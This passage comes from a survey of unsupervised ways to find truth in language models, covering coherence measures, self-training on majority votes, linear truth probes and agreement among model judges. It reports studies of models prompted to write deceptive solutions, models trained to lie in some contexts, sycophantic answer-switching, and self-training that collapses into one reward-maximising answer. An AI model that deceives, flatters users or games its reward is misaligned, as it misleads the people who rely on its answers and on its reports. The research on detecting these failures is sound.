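The small model's most coherent set of answers includes four false capitals and breaks no rule of logic. Under the better-informed model, the true answers are more predictable, but by less than we might expect. That model gives Sydney a probability of only 0.05, which adds 4.3 bits. Once Sydney has set the pattern, the other three wrong capitals get probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 and add only 2.6 bits between them. Four unrelated mistakes at 0.05 each would have added 17 bits. Because a systematic error adds most of its bits at the start, the true answers keep their advantage over a long list of questions only if each is, on average, at least as predictable as the next instance of the error.

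*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) supports part of this. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, with the rest shared among all the errors that the program writing the problems could have made. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model gave the correct solution 49%, and the figure stayed close to 50% in models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of test pairs.

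Krestnikov originally explained such results by description length, but withdrew that claim. Lengthening a false rule by adding constants to remember did not make the model less likely to follow it. One consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, also did slightly worse than the truth. The results are good evidence that a predictable error can do as well as the truth, but much weaker evidence that compression is the reason.

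### Tests of coherence

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a weak model can use coherence to judge a much stronger one. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, sometimes honestly and sometimes with an instruction to write incorrect but convincing solutions. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. When it read each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable the solutions became when the judge read them together:

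log₂ P(all the solutions) − Σ log₂ P(each solution alone).

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive argument has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it looks plausible on its own but fits poorly with related work.

This is a striking result for such a small judge, but the measure subtracts the individual probabilities, which favoured the deceptive solutions, from coherence. The theorems don't cover that difference. There was also no reason for GPT-5 to make the same mistake in all five solutions. If it had built them all on one false principle, they might have fitted together well. Qiu and colleagues say that deception that arises naturally, or through training against a detector, might also look different.

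They also used Gibbs sampling to improve a model's answers to GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters and had already had training as an assistant. In each of 40 rounds, it kept a random quarter of its current answers to 100 questions as examples and answered the rest again. Qiu and colleagues ran this 100 times with different questions, and later repeated the experiment with an additional test on 200 new questions:

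| | Start | After 40 rounds | Peak of the average curve | Average of each run's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 24.9% | 35.6% | – | 45.9% |
| Repeat, same questions | 23.3% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 56.2% |
| Repeat, new questions | 30.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 46.6% |

The 45.9% in the first experiment averages the best round of every run. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds gives a high figure even if accuracy never declines, so the ten-point drop from there to the final figure may not reflect a real decline. In the repeat, the average curve fell by only about one point after its peak. The final figures are the fairer measure, because an unsupervised method could not pick out each run's best round. They still show a clear gain, including on new questions, though the two experiments ended more than nine points apart. Meta, Llama's developer, reports 44.4% for this model with a different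 prompt, so much of the improvement may be ability that the starting prompt did not bring out.

In a third experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared priors by collecting eight models' answers to open-ended research questions and measuring their coherence under Qwen3 models of various sizes. Among small priors, base, chat and reasoning models gave similar results. Among larger ones, coherence agreed best with answer quality under base models, followed by reasoning models and then chat models. This fits the theory, since training a model to please people may pull it away from the distribution of true answers. But the experiment provides little evidence about truth, because it covered only eight models and measured quality by each model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

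### Too much coherence

In early runs of the GSM8K experiment, the sampler sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in the model's original probabilities, which did not depend on its recent answers.

Qiu and colleagues saw a different effect when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become easier to predict from one another for a reason unrelated to truth. The researchers picked the set-up that showed this most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results. They propose stopping earlier, using fewer questions or lowering β, though finding the right setting usually requires labels, as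 it did with ICM.

The danger is greater when a model trains on its own answers. In one common method, the model answers each problem several times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most frequent one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a maths model with 7 billion parameters. On two sets of problems, the model's best accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. On a third, larger set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled problems to find the peak and stopping training there.

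A model that gives every problem the same answer earns the maximum reward, because all its attempts agree. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, and received full reward for both.

If a majority answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and each round of training doubles its odds, its probability rises to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84, whether or not the answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

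He and colleagues tried five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The timing depended heavily on the model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a small model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one did not collapse during the experiment. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. He and colleagues think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

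The model also improved on other benchmarks even when it trained on 32 problems whose labels, its own majority answers, were nearly all wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests why wrong labels can do so little harm. Each training step combines the changes from a batch of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when they push the model in the same direction as one another.

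Wilson and colleagues measured this by comparing the average update from various labels with the average update from correct ones. A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, although the correction for noise can take an estimate slightly above 1:

| Source of the labels | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
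| Correct labels with errors that depend on answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| The same, with more errors | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors cancelled out, but the same number of errors from a shared rule ruined the update. The majority's errors on maths problems behaved like random ones. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the model's majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 difficult problems that it had previously got wrong and had not trained on, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Correct labels still worked better in the end, raising the accuracy of the model's majority answers on a standard maths benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority votes. The runs were too short to show whether a collapse would follow.

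Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, though they tested only mathematics. If a model believed that a country's capital is always its largest city, it would wrongly vote for Sydney, Toronto and Istanbul as the capitals of Australia, Canada and Turkey. These votes would all push the model toward the same false rule, so a larger batch would not cancel them out.

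## Simple and stable internal representation

A model that usually answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia may still have learned that the capital is Canberra. If so, its activations could be a better guide to the truth than its answers, but they also encode many other things. Two properties might distinguish truth from the rest. It may be simple to read from the activations, ideally with a linear probe, and the same probe should still work when the wording, topic or surrounding text changes.

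### Why truth might be a direction

Burns's essay argues in three steps that a language model's representation of truth should be simple. First, neural networks learn features that are useful for their task. For example, image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to track grammar and sentiment. Second, such features often correspond to directions in the activations, which a linear probe can read. In early models that turned each word into a list of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came close to "queen". Third, truth is useful for predicting text. If the first half of an article is accurate, the second half probably is too, so a model that detects the accuracy of the first half can better predict the second.

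Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model can gain this way. They imagine texts that make two claims, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability ρ both claims are true, and otherwise both contain random answers. If there are very many possible answers, a model that detects which kind of text it is reading saves

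H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second claim. That is 1 bit if half the texts are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Small networks trained on such texts first memorised the facts, then slowly came to separate true texts from false ones along a direction. In the simplest network, the answer it expects and the answer in the text largely cancel when they match, which leaves a shorter list of numbers. A later step rescales every list to the same length, so after a true claim the remaining numbers count for more and the next prediction becomes more confident.

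The evidence that real text has this pattern is indirect. In a collection of news articles, annotators labeled 2.1% of events "false", excluding events without a definite label. Two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if an article accurately reports that talks did not take place, the talks would be labeled false.

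In the simulation, the "true" answer is also just the one that the training texts usually give. If most texts said that bats are blind, the same mechanism would place "Bats are blind" on the true side.

### Is the truth simpler to decode than the expected answer?

Burns extends the argument to things that people don't know by imagining a prompt full of very hard questions with correct answers that the model knows and no person does. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers. To do so, he argues, it has to register that the answers so far were correct.

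Christiano accepted this, provided that "register" is understood broadly, but he did not think it settled the matter. He compared two ways of decoding a model's knowledge. One is to report the truth, as the direct translator does in the SmartVault example. The other is to give the answer that minimises the training loss, which may be what the human simulator would say. If truth is a single direction, reporting it is much simpler than working out what a labeller would think, so any method that favours simple probes should find that direction. This includes supervised methods, so simplicity is not a particular reason to do without labels.

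Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth is the simpler of the two, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave his hypothesis a 75–80% chance, but it allowed for models that do not represent truth simply by default, as long as developers could easily change the prompt or training so that they did. Most of his probability came from that allowance, so the two estimates are for slightly different claims. Burns guessed that Christiano would give the hypothesis about 60%, and he was unsure how much they disagreed.

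Christiano and Burns disagreed more clearly about concepts that humans lack. Christiano saw less reason for a model to store a simple truth value for an English sentence about something that only the model understands. Current models learn from human text, which ties their knowledge to sentences, so he wanted tests on systems without that tie, such as programs that play Go. Burns shared some of this worry, but he expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, and he asked Christiano to name a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that training text constantly reveals sentiment, whereas text by people who don't know an answer rarely reveals which answer is right.

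### How much linearity rules out

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many labellings a linear classifier can produce. If the activations of n statements have no special alignment, a probe with d weights and no constant can produce

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

of the 2ⁿ labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two activations and ten statements, that is 2 × (1 + 9) = 20 out of 1,024.

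Real models have far more activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 in each layer, the stages through which a model processes text. A linear probe on one layer can fit every labelling of 4,096 statements and half the labellings of 8,192 statements. For 40,000 statements it can fit only a tiny fraction of the labellings, but that is still about 10⁵⁷⁰⁰ of them.

Many of these could also give every statement the opposite score from its negation. A commenter on Burns's essay imagined a model that gives each fact its own axis, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. With three facts, all eight directions (±1, ±1, ±1) follow the negation rule, but only one labels every fact correctly. The commenter thought a real model more likely to store facts in groups, such as those one political party accepts and another rejects. The same problem would then arise with the groups.

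### Stability without labels

A feature that depends on wording should change when someone rephrases a statement, while its truth stays the same. Nora Belrose, Alex Mallen and others at the research group EleutherAI built this idea into VINC-S, a successor to CCS. It scores a direction w by

α · confidence(w) + γ · consistency(w) − β · spread(w).

The first two terms reward nearly the same properties as the CCS loss. Spread is the variance of the scores among paraphrases of the same statement. If "Bats are blind" and "Bats cannot see" score 0.9 and 0.1, the spread is 0.16. If they score −0.8 and −0.7, it is 0.0025. An optional fourth term uses labels. Linear algebra gives the best direction exactly.

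The researchers tested the method on models that Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, had trained to give false answers in some contexts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Averaged over all layers, the method's best settings reached 0.648, compared with 0.630 for a simple supervised probe and 0.611 for a mixture of confidence and negation consistency.

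Paraphrases helped slightly at most, and the negation term made the results worse. EleutherAI describes the experiments as largely unsuccessful. The experiments also relied on labels, since the researchers used labelled examples to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Even a perfect paraphrase test could not distinguish what is true from what a person believes, which is the main rival explanation, because someone who mistakenly believes that bats are blind also believes that they cannot see.

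Another way to remove unwanted features is to change the subtraction step in CCS. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, added one random word, such as "banana", to half of a set of film reviews and another, such as "shed", to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair contain the same random word, but it may not cancel, because the effect of the answer word can depend on it. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" text exceeds the "negative" one by 3 in reviews with "banana" and by 1 in reviews with "shed". CCS subtracts the overall average of 2, which leaves +1 for the "banana" reviews and −1 for the "shed" reviews. A probe can then satisfy the consistency loss by detecting "banana".

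Laurito and colleagues therefore average the two texts in each pair, sort the averages into clusters of similar activations, and subtract a separate mean for each cluster. In the example, both groups end up at 0. Working with averages should hide which of the two answers is true, so the clusters should not split along truth itself. The accuracies for the model Mistral-7B show where the method helps:

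| | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| A character's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| General claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| General claims, prompt in the voice of a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Clustering removed most of the damage from the random words, but it did not reduce the gap between the last two rows, where the wording of the prompt affects how well a probe trained without labels performs. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's. The method may also share CCS's trouble with unbalanced answers, since a small cluster is more likely to be unbalanced than a whole dataset.

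### Directions found with labels

Most evidence about whether truth directions are stable comes from supervised probes. This evidence tests whether a stable truth direction exists, but it cannot show that a method without labels would find it.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first checked that probes do not create the direction they find. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

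They then took up a failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had reported, in which supervised probes trained on plain statements did badly on statements with "not". Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations:

| Model | Topics on which probes did better than guessing |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
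| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is encouraging, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) as success, which is a very lenient standard. They also used only one layer from each model, and the results depend heavily on which layer is chosen.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of that form. But its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The probe had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but the two places do not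 belong together, so such a probe would classify it as false. In the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds of sentence correctly.

This helps to reconcile earlier findings. As Poulis and colleagues recount, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found directions that generalised across topics and sentence structures, while Lennart Bürger and others had found that capturing truth required two directions, one of which reverses under negation. At layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, each direction accounts for about a third of the variation related to truth. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for 38% of that variation and the other for about 10%, but the reversing direction fades in later layers. The two directions together therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues also read Llama-3.1-8B at around layer 12, so part of the model's failure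 on two topics may come from the choice of layer rather than the model's size.

Transfer to harder examples was a more persistent problem. A probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to facts about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country reached only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer, in a form that the probe trained on shorter lists had not picked up. For arithmetic, even a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these sums, so it may not have known the answers. Either result counts against using a single direction to generalise from easy examples to hard ones.

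Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the direction, leaving it almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Angles can exaggerate such differences, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their main model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has 8,192 activations per layer, but their data varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes may differ greatly in the unused dimensions and still classify every text the same way. The ordinary angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one did on the other's data, while a version that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it explained 98%. But Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained without the question often did worse when it was present, so the effect is not just an artefact of measuring angles.

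Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test. They trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own type and transferred well to the others, but all of them failed on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One of these datasets records sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, although deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The prompts in the other dataset instruct the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would get these labels backwards and score close to 0. The score of 0.55 means that the probes did not reliably track either literal truth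 or honesty once the prompt changed what the model was supposed to do.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside narrow ones, and that training on one type of truth finds a mixture of the two. But true statements have the opposite label in one dataset, so a direction that fits all the datasets cannot represent literal truth alone. The researchers also needed labels from each dataset to find this direction.

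Probes still failed on sycophancy in larger models. Probes for the other types of truth reached an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained as an assistant and 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.74 in the base models of both sizes. Training as an assistant apparently moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the model's activations, which is a reason to apply probes to base models where possible. The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

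### Four conditions for a belief

Stability is one of several things we would expect of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They can serve as a set of joint constraints like the one Burns had in mind, except that some need labels:

| Condition | What it requires | Does checking it need labels? |
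|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Yes |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, covers compound statements and gives paraphrases the same value | No |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works in every domain | Yes, to check that the reading is right in each domain |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Not to see whether changing it alters the output, but yes to see whether the output becomes more accurate |

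Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a requirement because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy can be tested only on questions with settled answers, which excludes much of economics and philosophy and most claims about the future. On settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or easy to verify online, so a direction that tracks any of these would also pass the accuracy test.

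Uniformity requires a single method of reading truth from a model. If a model stored truth along one direction but reversed it for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. Probes in the early layers of Llama show why the requirement is useful. They are almost perfectly accurate on one form of sentence, but their answers reverse on negated sentences, so they get almost all of those wrong.

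A feature that represents "what a human would say" could also meet all four conditions. It is accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and available for every topic, and it is clearly useful for predicting human text. Bao and colleagues likewise suspect that their probes capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

The condition that probes most often leave untested is whether the model uses the representation, since a probe can read information that the model never uses. To test this, Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama as it processed 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one type of truth raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and a test of plain facts may disadvantage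 the general direction, which also covers sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of the specific ones, and that a probe can read this sum even though the model uses only its parts.

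## Agreement between independent sources

Consistency, mutual predictability and simplicity are all properties of one model, and a mistake that is common in its training text can satisfy all three. A second source helps if it makes different mistakes. When two witnesses who have never met tell the same detailed story, the story is probably true, because they are unlikely to agree on the details by coincidence.

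### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Under some assumptions, we can infer how accurate each source is from the agreement between them. Suppose three judges label a large set of statements true or false, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Each judge is as likely to err on a true statement as on a false one. Their answers are also conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a statement is true, one judge's answer gives no further information about another's.

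Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The first and second judges agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, the first and third in 66%, and the second and third in 62%. Anyone can measure these rates without knowing the correct answers.

To get from agreement back to accuracy, we rescale both so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. An agreement rate a becomes 2a − 1, and an accuracy p becomes 2p − 1. For two judges with accuracies p and q,

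2a − 1 = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The rescaled agreement rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If u, v and w are the judges' rescaled accuracies, then uv = 0.48, uw = 0.32 and vw = 0.24, so

u² = (uv × uw) / vw = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The first judge's rescaled accuracy is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, which means an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.1. The three judges' accuracies are then either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in which case all three are usually wrong. The two solutions differ by the same swap of "true" and "false" that negation allows. Assuming that at least one judge beats chance rules out the second.

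Two judges are not enough, because many pairs of accuracies produce the same agreement rate. For example, a rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. The method also fails if one of the three judges guesses at random, because the equations for the other two judges' accuracies then divide zero by zero.

Once we know the judges' accuracies, we can weigh their answers. If half the statements are true and all three judges call one true, the odds that it is true are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1. If the first judge calls it true and the other two call it false, the odds slightly favor false, at 9.33 to 9.

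Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general version of this idea for medical records, where observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the right description. Their algorithm starts with a guess about the true answers. It uses the guess to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps.

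Steinhardt and Liang (2016) extended the approach from counts of right and wrong answers to scores for probabilities in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. Their method still needs three conditionally independent sources of information and still cannot detect a swap, but they show how to relax the independence assumption. For instance, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so three views of a handwritten digit may be independent only once we know both the digit and the style. The method can handle this if the views carry enough information to distinguish the styles.

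Logical rules can improve the estimates. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied six classifiers that sorted about 550,000 noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "fish". Nothing is both a city and a fish, so if two classifiers put a phrase in different categories, at least one is wrong. With seven categories that exclude one another, the estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 3.8 for the best earlier method. Such rules can also rule out swapping "belongs" and "does not belong", because a phrase in one of the seven categories would then belong to the other six, which exclude one another. But people have to supply these rules from their knowledge of the world, as with the rules in BeliefBank.

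### Coherent testimony in philosophy

Philosophers reached similar conditions by asking whether coherent beliefs are likely to be true. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable. He thought each witness's account needed at least a little credibility on its own. Laurence BonJour later argued that independence was enough.

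The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* proves that Lewis was right if independence means conditional independence. The example of the three judges shows why. A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 is equally likely to call a statement true whether it is true or false, so one report from such a judge leaves the odds unchanged, and so do a hundred.

When sources are independent and have some credibility, their agreement makes a story more probable. But the more coherent of two sets of reports is not necessarily the more probable. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, considers any measure of coherence calculated only from the probabilities of the reported statements. One such measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives a high value to agreement on something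 surprising. Another is just the probability that all the statements are true, which is close to what *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls coherence.

Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who report the same statement. Each is fully reliable with probability r. An unreliable witness pays no attention to the facts and makes the report with probability h, which is also the statement's probability before anyone speaks. After both reports, its probability is

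[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)].

Which of two statements is more probable can depend on r:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely statement (h = 0.1) | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Even chance (h = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Two unreliable witnesses seldom make the same unlikely statement by chance, so their agreement on one is strong evidence if witnesses are often reliable. If witnesses are rarely reliable, the statement's low starting probability matters more. A measure of coherence that does not depend on r ranks the two rows the same way in both columns, so it is wrong in one of them. The measure that favours surprising agreement is wrong at r = 0.1, and the joint probability is wrong at r = 0.5.

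This example does not rule out a measure that gives every case of full agreement the same value. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had already published a different proof in 2003. They found two sets of three statements whose order also reverses as the witnesses' reliability changes, even when both sets start with the same joint probability.

Agreement is still useful despite both results, since it raises the statement's probability in all four cells of the table. Using computer simulations, Staffan Angere also found that, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Some philosophers reject the proofs' assumptions. Michael Huemer, for example, disputes the standard definition of independence. But if the proofs hold, coherence alone cannot guarantee which set is more probable, and we also need to know how reliable the sources are.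 The three-judge calculation can estimate their reliability from many statements, as long as the judges err independently.

### When the judges share a mistake

If the judges instead follow popular opinion, matching it in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases and departing from it independently, they still agree with one another in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases. The arithmetic again gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these figures now measure agreement with popular opinion. If popular opinion is right about 60% of the statements, and the judges depart from it equally often whether it is right or wrong, their real accuracies are only 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. On a set made up entirely of popular misconceptions, their accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the assumption that judges beat chance selects 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 instead.

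A fourth judge allows a partial check of whether the judges' errors are independent. If they are, multiplying the rescaled agreement between judges 1 and 2 by that between judges 3 and 4 gives the same result as multiplying the rescaled agreement between judges 1 and 3 by that between judges 2 and 4. This equality usually fails if two of the judges copy each other. But it holds exactly if all four follow popular opinion, because popular opinion then takes the place of truth in the equations.

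Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if language models' errors may depend on one another in any way, then without further assumptions the models' answers cannot narrow down what share of the statements is true. Any share from 0 to 100% is consistent with the answers, because the models might produce the same pattern of answers for true statements as for false ones. It does not help to assume only that true statements get at least as many "true" answers as false statements do, because the numbers could still be equal.

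Outside information can narrow the range of possible values for the share of statements that are true. Suppose a model calls 60% of statements true, and tests on labelled examples show that it accepts at least 90% of true statements and rejects at least 80% of false ones. Then the true share is at least (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/0.8 = 50% and at most 0.6/0.9 ≈ 67%. This calculation does not assume independence, but it does require labelled examples.

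### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so their errors are probably not independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features.

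Independent models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement always depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. For example, if hard questions cause most of the errors, even models with nothing else in common will tend to fail on the same questions.

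Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took difficulty into account. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. For the nine models ρ was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

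In Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had kept the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only 7% to 14% of that gap. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of it, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence would predict almost 100%.

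The "correct" answer in this experiment was the majority view of 100 people, on sentences that people often interpret differently. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the majority. The experiment gives good evidence that the models' answers depend on one another, but it cannot show how often the models share a human mistake, because a mistake made by the majority would count as correct.

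Other tests also find that many sources can be worth only a few independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a different family adds more than a different prompt. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they forecast no better than one copy. Several unsupervised probes trained on one model are likely to have correlated errors too.

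Forecasting errors can make models look more dependent on each other than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance also have perfectly correlated errors, because neither can know the result. Some of the 568 outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

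Treating dependent votes as independent can reverse the result. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three models, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence counts agreement between those two as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when it uses the correct accuracy for each model. Discussion can also make models' votes more dependent. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models confidently agree on false claims when they talk in groups.

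### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check the truth. Economists developed it for surveys and online ratings. A person earns a high score when their answer helps predict someone else's, on the theory that informative answers are related because they are about the same world.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates the probability of one participant's answer A_t, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer A_s. The author of A_s receives

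log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

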